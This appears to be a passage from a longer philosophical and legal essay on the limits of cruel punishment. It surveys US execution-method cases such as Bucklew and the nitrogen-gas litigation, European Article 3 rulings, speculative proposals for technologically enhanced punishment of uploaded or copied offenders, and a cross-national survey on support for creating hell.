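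Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, asked whether every murderer on death row is more depraved than every child rapist. This is a hard question for the majority, because a robber who panics and shoots a shopkeeper may well be less wicked than a man who rapes children for years. In 2023, Florida's legislature declared that the Court had decided the case wrongly and made child rape punishable by death again. Tennessee followed in 2024. Both states probably hope that the present, more conservative Court will allow the penalty.

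Youngjae Lee saw that if most voters think child rapists deserve death, it is unclear on what basis a judge can tell them they are mistaken. Lee argues that judges should start from popular feeling, because punishment expresses a community's condemnation, and then test it against broader principles. Anger at a crime can be appropriate, but it can also be mixed with sadism or racial hatred, which a court should try to filter out. Even an accurate judgement about desert may conflict with human dignity, and the court then has a separate reason to refuse the punishment. This is sensible advice for a court that people trust, but in a settlement where the judges share the crowd's hatred, nobody would do the filtering.

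### How much pain an execution may cause

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bucklew v. Precythe* (2019) concerned a prisoner who agreed that the state could execute him. Russell Bucklew had murdered a man and then kidnapped and raped his former girlfriend. Missouri planned to execute him by injecting the sedative pentobarbital. A rare disease had given him tumours in his head, neck and throat, and he expected to choke on them while still partly conscious.

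Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for a majority of five, began with eighteenth-century English law. Some of its punishments, such as disembowelling the prisoner or burning him alive, "superadded" terror, pain or disgrace to death. Hanging could take several painful minutes, but almost nobody at the time thought it cruel, because the pain was not the purpose. The majority concluded that the amendment forbids methods that add pain well beyond what is needed to carry out a death sentence, but doesn't guarantee a painless death.

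To win, a prisoner must now prove three things:

- The state's method carries a substantial risk of severe pain.
- Another method, which the state could readily use, would significantly reduce that risk.
- The state has refused to switch without a legitimate penological reason, meaning one connected with the proper aims or running of punishment.

Bucklew proposed nitrogen gas. The majority replied that he had not worked out the details, that no state had ever tried it, and that he had no good evidence it would hurt less.

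He also argued that some methods, such as burning at the stake, are cruel whatever the alternatives. The majority held that even burning counted as cruel only because it was so much worse than the alternatives. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Eighth Amendment* (2019) points out that, on this reasoning, a punishment cannot have added any pain if no feasible alternative exists. So if two prisoners each face ten minutes of choking and only one of them can name a workable substitute, only that one has a case. The majority thought prisoners would rarely be unable to name one, partly because they may propose methods that their own state's law does not allow. Even if such cases are rare, it is odd for a ban on cruelty to depend on what equipment is available.

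The test doesn't depend on what the prisoner did, so a state can't defend extra pain by arguing that a murderer deserves it. The majority treats "pain for pain's sake" as the mark of a cruel method. The majority also remarks that a painless death isn't guaranteed to most people, "including most victims of capital crimes." That remark isn't part of the test, but it suggests that murderers are in a poor position to complain.

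*Bucklew* would therefore forbid the judges to torture the commandant for a week before hanging him. However, the test compares a method of punishment with the sentence and assumes the sentence itself is acceptable. If a settlement's law made a year of agony the sentence, the test would not forbid it, because the agony would not be added to anything else. American courts would still reject such a sentence because the founders meant to outlaw the old tortures, but a charter that borrowed only the test would lack that reason.

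### Nitrogen gas in Alabama and Louisiana

States soon began using nitrogen, the gas Bucklew had wanted, and prisoners began asking courts to block it. Alabama killed Kenneth Smith with nitrogen in January 2024 after the Supreme Court refused to stop the execution, with its three liberal justices dissenting, Courthouse News reported. Staff strap the prisoner to a gurney, fit a mask over his face and feed pure nitrogen into it until he dies from lack of oxygen. By June 2026, Alabama had killed seven people this way and Louisiana one.

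The Louisiana case was Jessie Hoffman's, in March 2025. The trial judge found that nitrogen probably added pain and that a firing squad would be a reasonable alternative, according to the appeal ruling published by FindLaw. The Fifth Circuit, the regional appeal court, overruled the judge two to one, saying that experts on both sides had called nitrogen painless and had agreed that shooting would hurt more. The Supreme Court let the execution go ahead. The three liberal justices dissented, and so did Gorsuch (2025), in *Hoffman v. Westcott*, on a different point, Hoffman's claim that the gas would interfere with his Buddhist practice.

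In October 2025 Anthony Boyd asked to be executed in Alabama by firing squad instead of nitrogen. The brief from the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2025) opens its list of legal questions with the murder he took part in. The killers taped Gregory Huguley to a bench, poured petrol on him and burned him alive over a $200 debt. Under *Bucklew*, the murder is irrelevant to whether nitrogen is cruel. The state's lawyers presumably put it first because they expect judges to be less troubled by a few minutes' suffocation after reading about the murder.

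The Court again refused to step in and gave no reasons. In her *Boyd v. Hamm* dissent, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, Justice Sonia Sotomayor (2025) told readers to start the stopwatch on their phones and watch the seconds climb. According to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Alabama Executes Anthony Boyd*, the dissent relied on evidence that a prisoner executed with nitrogen might be conscious of suffocating for up to seven minutes, whereas a firing squad would make him unconscious in three to six seconds. Alabama executed Boyd with nitrogen the same day.

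#### The trial of the method

Those rulings all came from hurried applications, often on the day of the execution. The first full court trial of the method came in April 2026, in the case of Jeffery Lee, who had murdered two people during a robbery in 1998. His jury voted seven to five for life imprisonment, but the judge overrode it and sentenced him to death. Federal judge Emily Marks heard eleven witnesses over three days. She found that a prisoner is conscious for about one to three minutes of "severe air hunger", a desperate need to breathe that patients compare to drowning. She accepted expert testimony that air hunger can be worse than pain because it brings a fear of dying. All four autopsies of prisoners executed this way showed signs that their lungs had suddenly filled with fluid.

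Marks nevertheless upheld the method. She reasoned that the distress came mainly from the prisoner's knowledge that he was about to die and his body's instinct to survive, so it didn't go well beyond what a death sentence involves. In *Lee v. Commissioner, Alabama Department of Corrections* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit accepted all her findings but reached the opposite conclusion. The three judges observed that counting to 60 or 180 "is not a quick exercise", and held that suffering of this kind for that long is severe pain beyond death itself.

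Both courts agreed about what the prisoner feels and for how long. They disagreed about how much of that suffering is part of dying and how much the gas adds, which no expert on breathing can settle. The appeal judges seem to have the stronger argument. Some fear is part of any execution that the prisoner knows about, but the panic of being unable to breathe comes from the method, since a man facing a firing squad also knows he is about to die and can still breathe.

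The day after that ruling, Marks found that a firing squad was feasible and would significantly reduce the risk, and she permanently barred Alabama from using nitrogen on Jeffery Lee. The state asked the Supreme Court to lift her order, and the Court refused on 11 June. Justices Thomas, Alito and Gorsuch would have sided with Alabama, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court prohibits Alabama from using nitrogen gas for execution* (2026) reported.

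The refusal is probably weak evidence of the Court's view of nitrogen executions. The Court gave no reasons, and lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Alabama Fails in Supreme Court's Newest Emergency Docket Test* (2026) pointed out that Alabama was asking it to bypass the normal appeal and set aside a final judgment reached after a trial. If the Court had agreed, Lee would have been dead before it could consider the merits. The Eleventh Circuit did not publish its opinion as a precedent, so later panels need not follow it. In Louisiana, the Fifth Circuit's more lenient ruling still stands.

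Marks's order left Alabama two other methods, lethal injection and the electric chair. According to ABC News' *Judge bars Alabama nitrogen gas execution, says method is unconstitutionally cruel* (2026), she wrote that prisoners would probably challenge any method, however humane, and that nobody can deliberately end a life "without some risk of pain." The Equal Justice Initiative, an advocacy group, reports in *Alabama Executes Jeffery Lee Despite Jury Vote for Life* (2026) that Alabama executed Lee by injection on 17 September 2026. He had sued over lethal injection in 2016, but that case ended when he chose nitrogen. The amendment had protected him from nitrogen, but no court ever decided whether lethal injection was cruel.

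### Article 3 and the conduct of the victim

The European Court of Human Rights holds that Article 3 applies "irrespective of the victim's conduct". The victim here is the person who suffers the ill-treatment, so the term includes a murderer whom the police torture. The court used this principle in a 1978 case about British interrogation of suspected terrorists in Northern Ireland and has repeated it ever since.

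*Tyrer v. United Kingdom*, also from 1978, concerned a sentence of three strokes of the birch. A court on the Isle of Man had imposed it on Anthony Tyrer, a fifteen-year-old who had assaulted a senior pupil at his school. Two policemen held him over a table with his trousers and underpants down while a third beat him. The birch raised his skin without cutting it, and he was sore for about ten days.

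The European court decided by six votes to one that the birching was degrading, though not severe enough to be torture or inhuman punishment. It treated Tyrer's violent offence as irrelevant. The island's government said that birching deterred crime and that residents supported it. The judges replied that no deterrent effect can justify a punishment that Article 3 forbids, and that people may have supported birching precisely because it humiliates.

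The court also gave no weight to the possibility that Tyrer might have been sent to detention instead, which some boys would have liked even less. A penalty can be milder than another and still be degrading. This is almost the reverse of *Bucklew*, where a prisoner loses if he cannot name a better alternative.

*Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010) tested the rule with a far worse offender and a much stronger reason to hurt him. Magnus Gäfgen, a law student, kidnapped and killed an eleven-year-old boy, Jakob von Metzler, and collected a ransom from his parents. The Frankfurt police arrested him while they still hoped to find Jakob alive. On the deputy chief's orders, an officer warned Gäfgen that a specially trained person would cause him considerable pain if he stayed silent. Within about ten minutes, Gäfgen revealed where the body was.

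The court found that the threat was inhuman treatment, though not torture. It held that Article 3 permits no exceptions, whatever the suspect has done and even if somebody's life is at risk. German judges had convicted the two officers but imposed small suspended fines, which the European court thought far too light to deter others. Gäfgen continued to serve his life sentence.

The police wanted information, not retribution, so the case isn't directly about punishment. But like Kramer's rule against torturing prisoners for information, it makes the commandant's judges very hard to defend, because they have no lives to save.

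Under both *Tyrer* and *Gäfgen*, what an offender deserves has no bearing on what officials may do to his body or threaten to do to it. *Vinter and Others v. United Kingdom* (2013) extends Article 3 to the length of imprisonment. Douglas Vinter had received a life sentence for murdering a colleague, and he murdered his wife while on supervised release. Jeremy Bamber had killed five members of his family, and Peter Moore had killed four men. English law required all three to stay in prison until they died, unless a minister released them on compassionate grounds, which in practice was possible only if they were incapacitated or close to death.

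The court ruled by sixteen votes to one that a life sentence must allow some prospect of release and a possibility of review. It pointed to international support for a first review within twenty-five years. Its main reason was that a prisoner with no prospect of release can never atone, however much he changes. It accepted that a whole-life sentence may be "condign", or fully deserved, when the judge imposes it, but held that it may become unjust over time.

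A strict retributivist will object that the crime hasn't changed, so if Bamber deserved to die in prison in 1986, he still deserves it now, whatever he has learned since. The court answers that a state imprisons people for several purposes, including public safety and reform, and the balance between these can shift. This is a good argument for holding a review, but it does not guarantee release. The court counts punishment as a legitimate ground for keeping someone in prison, so a reviewer may decide that he has still not served long enough for what he did.

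In *Hutchinson v. United Kingdom* (2017), the European court accepted the existing English system after English judges had interpreted the minister's power more generously, and courts in England still pass whole-life sentences.

### Whether desert comes back into Article 3

Critics of the European approach can fairly say that the prisoner's conduct is sometimes relevant. The judges in *Vinter* agreed that a "grossly disproportionate" sentence would violate Article 3, though they expected such sentences to be rare. Judging whether a sentence is disproportionate requires knowing what the prisoner did. Life imprisonment is not inhuman for five murders, but it presumably would be for stealing a bicycle.

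The court had said something similar in *Soering v. United Kingdom* (1989), about a young German who faced a possible death sentence in Virginia for murdering his girlfriend's parents. It said a death sentence could be inhuman or degrading if, among other things, it was disproportionate to the gravity of the crime. In *Babar Ahmad and Others v. United Kingdom* (2012), it let Britain extradite terrorism suspects to the United States partly because life sentences would not be grossly disproportionate to the serious crimes they were accused of.

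The European court also has a version of the "superadded" test. Since all punishment involves some suffering and humiliation, Article 3 covers only what goes beyond the amount inevitable in a legitimate punishment. This is close to Gorsuch's reasoning, and the main difference is which punishments count as legitimate. Nearly all the member countries have abolished the death penalty, and since 2010 the court has treated it as incompatible with the Convention. The court therefore never has to decide how many minutes of suffocation a lawful execution may involve. If it did, it might find it as hard as the American court has to avoid comparing one method of execution with another.

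So the objection succeeds against anyone who thinks Article 3 ignores desert, but it does not show that desert can justify torture. In the European cases, a prisoner's guilt can make a long prison term acceptable, but it has never made birching or the threat of pain acceptable. The judges first accept imprisonment as a kind of punishment that states may use, and only then ask whether a term is excessive. Under Article 3, the commandant's crimes could keep him in prison for life, subject to review, but would not permit his guards to hurt him.

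The word "inhuman" remains a weak point in Article 3. The court says that whether treatment is severe enough to violate the article depends on all the circumstances, such as its length and the victim's age and health. It has not listed guilt among those circumstances when officials deliberately cause physical pain. But a judge who wanted to allow a harsh new punishment, such as permanent isolation in a bare cell, could describe it as a form of detention and then ask only whether it was grossly disproportionate to the crime, a test that punishments for the worst offenders would nearly always pass.

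## Thousand-year sentences and simulated copies of historical wrongdoers

Even the cruelest states have been able to punish only one body per prisoner, usually for a few decades at most. In 2013, philosophers at Oxford began to ask what would happen to punishment if technology removed those limits. Their examples are speculative, but they are useful for testing a rule against cruelty, because some of these punishments could be far worse than any in history even if no single hour looked like torture.

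### Roache and the killers of Daniel Pelka

Daniel Pelka was four when he died in Coventry in March 2012. His mother, Magdalena Łuczak, and his stepfather, Mariusz Krężołek, had starved him, beaten him, held him under water until he passed out, and force-fed him salt when he asked for a drink. In August 2013 a court gave each of them a life sentence with a minimum of thirty years. In *Enhanced punishment*, a blog post published the day they were sentenced, the philosopher Rebecca Roache called this "almost laughably inadequate". The couple would have clean cells, regular meals, exercise and a complaints procedure, though they had allowed Daniel nothing of the kind.

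Roache had no sympathy with calls for the death penalty. She described four ways in which technology might one day make a sentence harsher:

- **Life extension.** If medicine could stop ageing, a life sentence could last several hundred years.
- **Mind uploading.** A computer could run a scan of the offender's brain so fast that he experienced a thousand years in a day.
- **Altered time perception.** Prisons could use research on how people experience time to make a sentence pass as slowly as possible.
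- **Robot guards.** Human guards need reasonably contented prisoners for their own safety, but robots would not.

She seriously doubted that uploading would ever be feasible as a punishment, because nobody could be sure that it would move the offender into the computer rather than only copy him or kill him. Still, she concluded that technology could make punishment more severe "without resorting to inhumane methods", and added that people would disagree about what is humane.

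In 2014, after *Aeon* magazine interviewed Roache, newspapers and websites presented her as an advocate of these punishments. She replied in *The future of punishment* that she endorsed none of them and was asking what they reveal about punishment. She said she was not a pure retributivist, though she was open to the idea that retribution matters. The New Atlantis, an American magazine, rejected her distinction between considering an idea and endorsing it. The distinction is a good one, but her original post had blurred it by asking how "we" could make sure that such criminals are sufficiently punished, and she admitted that the post was much more emotional than her usual work. In 2013 she did endorse the views that the sentence was too light, that retribution was appropriate in this case, and that the new methods deserved a debate. She had also believed that thirty years was the most an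 English court could impose, until readers told her about whole-life sentences.

In *More cyborg justice*, Roache argues that nobody would choose what Daniel went through over thirty years in prison, so the sentence is less severe than the crime. The law forbids anything much worse. She thinks pure retributivists would probably have to support using technology to make the punishment more severe if it could do so without making the punishment inhumane.

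If, as this comparison assumes, a punishment is proportionate only when people would find it hard to choose between it and the crime, then the proportionate punishment for torturing a child to death is about as bad as being tortured to death. No punishment that bad could be humane, whatever technology was used to inflict it. A retributivist can avoid this result by saying that the worst crimes should receive the heaviest sentences a decent state uses, which English law already provides.

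### Replies to Roache

David Wallace argued similarly in the comments under the first post that whips, racks and starvation diets are "mature technologies", and that Britain refuses to use them even on people who have done comparable things to others. Britain has therefore already rejected the idea that an offender must suffer as much as the victim. People who still hold that idea don't need new methods, because they can use the old ones.

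Roache answered that the harshest current sentences could be more unpleasant without being inhumane, and that technology might fill this "humanity gap". Owen Schaefer doubted that the gap was large. Most prisoners prefer life in prison to death, so a state that extended murderers' lives might be doing them a favour. The state could make the extra years worse than death, but that would be psychological torture, and beatings or isolation would cost less. Schaefer's argument works well for life extension, because a prisoner without the extra years would be dead. It does not work for punishment in general, since ten years in prison harms a burglar without making his life worse than death.

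Roache had given *Aeon*'s interviewer the opposite view. Pacific Standard's *Radical Life Extension and Time-Slowing Drugs* quotes her as saying that many of the worst criminals "seem to get out of that punishment by dying." The Next Web (2018) reported that Łuczak later killed herself in prison. But if long life became normal, refusing to extend a prisoner's life might be the harsher choice. *Lifespan Enhancement and Punishment*, on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, which also published Roache's posts, considers whether such a refusal would be like denying a prisoner medicine, or whether criminals forfeit their claim to such treatment.

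Anders Sandberg, who was working with Roache on a paper about these questions, pointed out that life extension could make sentences worse without anyone intending it. Some courts already impose terms of several hundred years, knowing that the prisoner will die long before the end. If everyone gained access to life extension, those prisoners would have to serve the whole term. A ban on *deliberately* inflicting extreme suffering might not cover this, since no judge or legislator would have chosen it.

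Luke Davies, also writing for Practical Ethics, argued that time-slowing drugs and sped-up sentences would be torture, though he admitted he had no principle for distinguishing torture from severe but fair punishment. *And Now For Something Reprehensible* (2013), a post on the longevity research website Fight Aging!, warned that states soon use methods designed for the worst offenders on anyone without the power to resist.

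In a part of the interview that Gizmodo republished, Roache also asks whether it is really acceptable to imprison someone for most of the only life he will ever have, or whether people accept this only because they are used to it. As a possible alternative, she imagines a drug that makes an offender feel intense empathy for the victim and remorse for the crime. This might satisfy retributivists who mainly want wrongdoers to understand what they did. But if the remorse were agonising and the offender had not agreed to take the drug, an anti-cruelty rule should forbid that agony like any other.

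### A thousand years in under nine hours

Roache took her figures for uploading from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that a mind running a million times faster than a human brain could do a millennium of thinking in eight and a half hours. The exact figure is about eight hours and 46 minutes. Roache adds that a few more hours would allow several centuries of rehabilitation, so the offender could return to society by sunset.

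The table shows how long some ordinary events would last for a prisoner running at that speed.

| Event | Time outside | Time for the prisoner |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 8 hours 46 minutes | 1,000 years |
| Wait for a first review after 25 years | 13 minutes | 25 years |
| A short visit | 10 minutes | 19 years |
| Wait for an appeal | 1 month | About 83,000 years |

The prisoner could have no normal contact with anyone outside. If a visitor took three seconds to greet him, he would wait five weeks for the end of the greeting. Davies raises a similar worry about drugs that speed up thought, which would confine the prisoner to his own mind because the world could not keep up. Other simulated people could talk to an uploaded prisoner at his own speed, but any who were conscious would be serving the thousand years as well, and he would still be alone if none were. The UN's current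 prison rules forbid solitary confinement for more than fifteen consecutive days, and at this speed he would experience fifteen days in 1.3 seconds.

Nobody could correct a mistake in time, either. If new evidence cleared the prisoner the next morning, he would already have served the full sentence. The European Court of Human Rights relied on periodic review to make life imprisonment acceptable, and a review board probably could not meet within thirteen minutes.

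A charter for distant settlements would therefore have to measure punishment by the time the prisoner experiences. If it limited sentences to thirty years without saying whose years it meant, a settlement could run a simulated prisoner fast enough to experience thirty million years within the limit. The charter would also have to count duration as part of what makes suffering extreme, because most people would find a thousand years in a clean simulated cell monstrous even if the prisoner was never in agony.

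### Sapolsky's fantasy and a copy of Hitler

Sapolsky (2017) opens his book *Behave* with a fantasy he has had since childhood. He fights his way into Hitler's bunker, overpowers Hitler and arrests him for crimes against humanity. He would then like to sever Hitler's spine, leaving him able to feel but not move. He would also blind and deafen him, keep him alive on a respirator and give him a cancer that made every cell hurt. When Sapolsky immerses himself in this fantasy, his heart beats faster and his fists clench.

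He insists he would never want to act on the fantasy. He opposes the death penalty, doesn't believe in evil and doubts that punishment should have any place in criminal justice. Stanford, his university, quotes him comparing an offender to a car with damaged brakes. The car is dangerous to drive, but nobody would say locking it in a garage served justice.

Sapolsky's account is good evidence that a person can reject the arguments for torture and still want to inflict it. It doesn't show how common this wish is, or that Hitler deserved to be tortured. The fantasy is harmless as long as nobody can bring Hitler back, but a convincing simulated copy would give people who share the fantasy someone to hurt.

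Hitler shot himself in 1945 and no scan of his brain exists, so engineers would have to reconstruct him from speeches, films, letters, medical notes and the memoirs of people who knew him. They would have to guess the rest, which would be most of his mind. They could make thousands of slightly different versions in the hope that one was close, but they would have no original to check them against. A copy of the camp commandant would be much more accurate, because his captors could scan his living brain.

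### Whether a copy deserves anything

Suppose both copies are conscious, since otherwise nobody would suffer and the punishment would fail. Whether they deserve to suffer depends on what must connect a wrongdoer with the person later punished for the wrong. The table compares four possible requirements.

| What desert requires | Scan of the commandant | Reconstruction of Hitler |
|---|---|---|
| The same living body or brain | Deserves nothing | Deserves nothing |
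| Memories and character taken directly from the offender's brain | Deserves punishment | Deserves nothing |
| Memories and character that come from the offender by any route, including records | Deserves punishment | Might deserve some, if it is accurate enough |
| Having done the deed oneself | Depends on whether a scan moves or copies a person | Deserves nothing |

Requiring the same body would make uploading useless as a punishment. It would also help offenders. If the commandant were dying and had himself scanned to live on in a computer, he would no longer be guilty. That seems wrong, because he would remember his crimes and might be proud of them.

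Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, holds that a person's identity over time consists of bodily and psychological continuity, and calls the bodily part "morally trivial". The psychological part includes the links between an experience and the memory of it, between an intention and the act that carries it out, and between different expressions of a lasting character trait. These links can be strong or weak, and Parfit thought that the weaker an offender's links to his earlier self, the less punishment he deserves. He later gave the example of a Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses at ninety that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty, and who may no longer deserve any punishment.

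On Parfit's view, a fresh scan of the commandant deserves whatever the commandant deserves. The same view also counts strongly against a thousand-year sentence. If seventy years can weaken psychological links enough to reduce what someone deserves, a prisoner three centuries into his sentence may have very little in common with the man who ran the camp. Most of the punishment would then fall on someone who deserved much less of it, or none. Other believers in desert deny that guilt fades this way, but they need another explanation for why the old prizewinner seems a poor target for punishment.

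The main question about a reconstruction of Hitler is where its memories come from. Traudl Junge, one of his secretaries, took down his will in the bunker and later described the scene. If engineers used her account to give the copy a memory of dictating the will, the memory would be roughly accurate, but it would come from what she saw and from their guesses about what he felt. As Steuwer (2020) explains in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, Parfit thought psychological links were important whatever caused them. One might therefore accept memories that reached the copy through Junge's memoirs, but this reasoning would not cover memories the engineers invented, which might torment the copy with guilt over a murder that never happened.

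Many people think that only the person who did a deed can deserve punishment for it, even if someone else has perfect memories of doing it. Suppose a drug gives a robber's identical twin vivid memories of committing the robbery. The twin might confess sincerely, but he would still be innocent. The reconstruction is in much the same position, since it did not exist until someone switched on the computer.

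The engineers would also have to choose Hitler's age. A copy of him as he was in 1908, when the Vienna art academy rejected him for the second time, would not have killed anyone or remember killing anyone. Someone who still wanted to torture it would be punishing it only for having Hitler's name and face.

In an interview, Parfit (1995) said that metaphysics should affect our attitudes in cases like these, and he rejected the view that facts put no limits on what we may care about. Some people might still ignore the metaphysics and hate anything that thought it was Hitler. Retributivists have a particular reason to agree with Parfit, because they forbid punishing the innocent, and the reconstruction is innocent on most of the views in the table.

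### How much punishment many copies deserve

A computer can run a scan more than once. Pummer (2014), in *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, shows that such copying causes trouble for the idea that people deserve to suffer. He imagines murdering an old woman because she cut in front of him at the grocery store. A week later he has sincerely repented, and punishing him would benefit nobody, but many people think he still deserves to be punished. Then a drunk driver destroys most of his body. Surgeons put the left half of his brain into one cloned body and the right half into another, and two men, "Lefty" and "Righty", wake up, each with a half that can support his whole personality.

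Suppose that the murder deserves twenty years in prison. The argument then has four steps:

1. If only Lefty had survived, he would have been the murderer and would have deserved twenty years.
2. Whether somebody else exists in another cottage makes no difference to what Lefty deserves, so he still deserves twenty years when Righty also survives.
3. The same reasoning applies to Righty.
4. Together they deserve forty years for one murder.

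This conflicts with another plausible idea, that dividing a person cannot by itself increase the total punishment deserved. Pummer concludes that people must give up this idea, the assumption in step 2, or the belief in desert.

If each copy deserves the original's full punishment, total deserved suffering has no limit. A million copies of the commandant, each deserving a thousand years, would deserve a billion years in total, and a settlement with enough computers could inflict it all in one day. The settlement could keep increasing the punishment by adding computers, without the infinite God on which Jonathan Edwards based his case for unlimited punishment.

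Pummer raises a further puzzle about people who merge. Angela deserves twenty years for one crime and Barbara fifteen for another. If the two fuse, the resulting person presumably deserves something in between. Now suppose that Angela first divides into a million people, each of whom deserves twenty years, and they all fuse with Barbara. The million might seem to outweigh Barbara and push the sentence up, although nobody has committed another crime. *There's No Need to Rethink Desert* replies that people deserve punishment only *for* particular acts. The merged person answers for two acts, Angela's and Barbara's, however many people Angela divided into. This solves the fusion puzzle, but the article accepts that before they fuse, each of the million deserves the full twenty years, so the punishment deserved for one crime can still total twenty million years of prison.

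There are other ways to assign the debt, and each has its own difficulty:

- **The copies share one sentence.** An offender facing thirty years can make a thousand copies of himself, so that each serves eleven days.
- **One served sentence clears the debt for all of them.** The commandant can have a copy serve his thousand years during the day and go home in the evening.
- **Copying cancels the debt.** The offender goes free because he is no longer clearly the same person as anyone who exists.

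The last answer follows if only the wrongdoer can deserve punishment and nobody remains the same person after splitting. If both views are true, a murderer could escape justice by being copied, which would be strange. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* (2020) argues that theories of identity which rule out splitting are deeply problematic, especially for criminal punishment.

Letting one copy serve the sentence for all of them fits the way people talk about paying a debt to society, but it is very unfair to that copy. He remembers the crime no better than the others, and he suffers for a thousand years so that they can go free. If an offender copies himself, it seems most reasonable to hold every copy responsible, since each is as guilty as he was. *Fission Theories of Original Guilt* (Effingham 2022) defends the doctrine that all human beings share Adam's guilt, using the idea that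 responsibility passes to everyone who results from a division. A settlement that accepted this doctrine could imply that everybody alive deserves punishment.

Even if every copy is guilty, it doesn't follow that anyone has a reason to make more. Someone who thinks deserved suffering is positively good might have such a reason, because each tormented copy would add to the good in the world. If nothing else counted against it, the best use of a galaxy could be to fill it with suffering Hitlers. I think few retributivists would accept this. They can avoid it by saying, as Shelly Kagan allows, that giving people what they deserve only removes something bad. On that view, making a copy would create something bad, an unpunished wrongdoer, and punishing him would only remove it while adding a great deal of pain.

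### Making someone in order to punish them

Many people would say it is wrong to create a conscious being in order to hurt it, whatever it deserves. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, discusses a related objection to having a child in certain circumstances. Jane has a disease that will kill her painlessly at about forty, and any child of hers would have it too. If everyone has a right to a full life, one could argue that Jane would wrong a child by causing it to exist with a right that nobody can fulfil. Parfit answers that if he were the child, he would be glad to be alive and would waive the right. He admits that another child might not waive it, and that the objection might then have some force.

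Parfit's answer does not help people who make a copy in order to torment it. The copy would have nothing to be glad about and would surely not waive its right. Its makers also could not say, as Jane could, that its life was worth living overall.

A retributivist may reply that Hitler forfeited his right not to be hurt, but this works only if the copy *is* Hitler. If it isn't, its makers have created an innocent person, given him memories of mass murder and tortured him for them. If a scan of the commandant is the commandant, starting the program is more like waking a prisoner than creating one, and the objection is much weaker. The objection is therefore strongest against reconstructions, for which the case that they deserve punishment is also weakest.

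There is still little reason to run the commandant's brain scan. Unlike the rapist on his island, he is dead and enjoys no reward for his crimes, and leaving the scan in storage endangers nobody. Anyone who insists on running it must think that death is not enough and that he should also feel pain. An anti-cruelty rule that covers every being that can feel would forbid inflicting that pain, and its drafters would not have to decide whether the copy was really him.

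### The politics of virtual hells in *Surface Detail*

Physics Today's *Computing hell* (2013) describes Iain M. Banks's science fiction novel *Surface Detail* (2010), set in a galaxy where many civilisations can record a person's consciousness and insert it into simulated worlds, including horrific hells. Some species support the hells because they discourage bad behaviour, and others call them a moral outrage. The two sides agree to settle the question with a vast simulated war, which spares the living but commits the hells' opponents to letting the torture continue if they lose.

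In Banks's novel, supporters of the hells defend them as a deterrent, and a real government would probably do the same, since a practical reason sounds better than a wish for revenge. But a hell can deter people only if they believe in it, so a convincing fake, like the films of the rapist in his prison clothes, would work just as well. Someone who knew this and still insisted on real victims would need another reason, most obviously that the victims deserve to suffer.

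## A survey on creating hell for evil people

The essay on ideological fanaticism reports a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries about creating a hell, an idea it says originally seemed extremely far-fetched. Of the 1,084 people whose answers passed the quality checks, a substantial minority said that if hell didn't exist, humans should create it. People who want a hell would presumably also want an anti-cruelty rule to allow one, so the survey roughly indicates how many people might ask for an exemption for deserved suffering.

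### The questions and the answers

The six countries were the United States, which is mostly Christian; Britain and China, where most people are atheist or agnostic; and Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, which are mostly Muslim. Respondents rated three statements on a seven-point scale, and the writers counted a 5 or higher as agreement. In shortened form, the statements were:

- Humans should create hell if it doesn't exist, so that all evil people suffer extremely and forever.
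- The world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever.
- I would create such a system if I could.

Respondents also chose how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, with eleven options from "not at all" through minutes and hours to millions of years and "forever". Finally, they used a slider to show what share of the world's people deserve unbearable pain forever.

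The essay's main results count only people who agreed with a statement, chose "forever", and put the share at 1 per cent or more (over 80 million people). The table compares this combined measure with agreement alone.

| Statement | Combined measure: US, UK, Pakistan | Combined measure: China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey | Agreement alone: US, UK | Agreement alone: China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
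|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% | 18–20% | 51–57% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% | 13–18% | 39–53% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% | 15% | 35–52% |

Pakistan is grouped with the United States and Britain on the combined measure because so many Pakistani respondents did not meet one of its three conditions. Of the Pakistani respondents, 51 per cent agreed that humans should create hell, 25 per cent agreed and also chose "forever", and only 10.5 per cent met all three conditions. The writers think inconsistent answers explain much of this fall, but some of these respondents may have answered consistently. A person who wants a hell for a few thousand of history's worst murderers would put the share far below 1 per cent, so the combined measure excludes her.

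More than half of all respondents said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter said at least 7 per cent, or over half a billion people. Yet when asked how long the most evil people should suffer, only 18 to 19 per cent of the American and British respondents chose "forever", compared with 32 to 43 per cent in the other countries. So quite a few people apparently think that somebody deserves endless agony but that nobody should suffer it. Some of them probably answered carelessly. Others may have thought that nobody has the right to inflict what such people deserve.

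People who wanted to create hell also tended to score higher on a test of sadism, with a correlation of 0.25 (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match). Wanting to create hell correlated with several items about fanaticism, at 0.26 to 0.37. The strongest of these correlations was with a statement that society should make sure people always follow the respondent's core beliefs, whether or not they agree with them. All these correlations are modest. At 0.25, sadism accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in answers about hell, so most people who endorsed hell were probably not unusually sadistic. Some people also tend to agree with any statement in a survey, which would produce weak correlations between almost any two statements.

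### Whose answers counted

The survey excluded almost two-thirds of its respondents. To stay in the sample, people had to pass two attention checks, say that they had answered with complete honesty, and give a plausible age or year of birth. Their answers also had to be consistent. For example, someone who said that 80 per cent of people deserve extremely happy lives and, three questions later, that 60 per cent deserve unbearable pain forever was excluded, because the two figures add up to 140 per cent. The limit was 110 per cent, which allowed for some arithmetic errors.

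They also tried a stricter filter, keeping only people who were fluent in the survey's language, gave figures that added up to no more than 100 per cent, and wrote comments that showed serious thought. The remaining 748 people gave similar but somewhat less retributive answers.

Only 13 per cent of Pakistan's respondents met the ordinary criteria, and the writers call it their least reliable sample. If each country had supplied a sixth of the original respondents, 13 per cent would be about 67 Pakistanis, and 10.5 per cent of those would be seven people. That group is too small to support conclusions about a country of some 250 million. The average country kept about 180 people, so chance alone could easily move a national figure by five percentage points in either direction.

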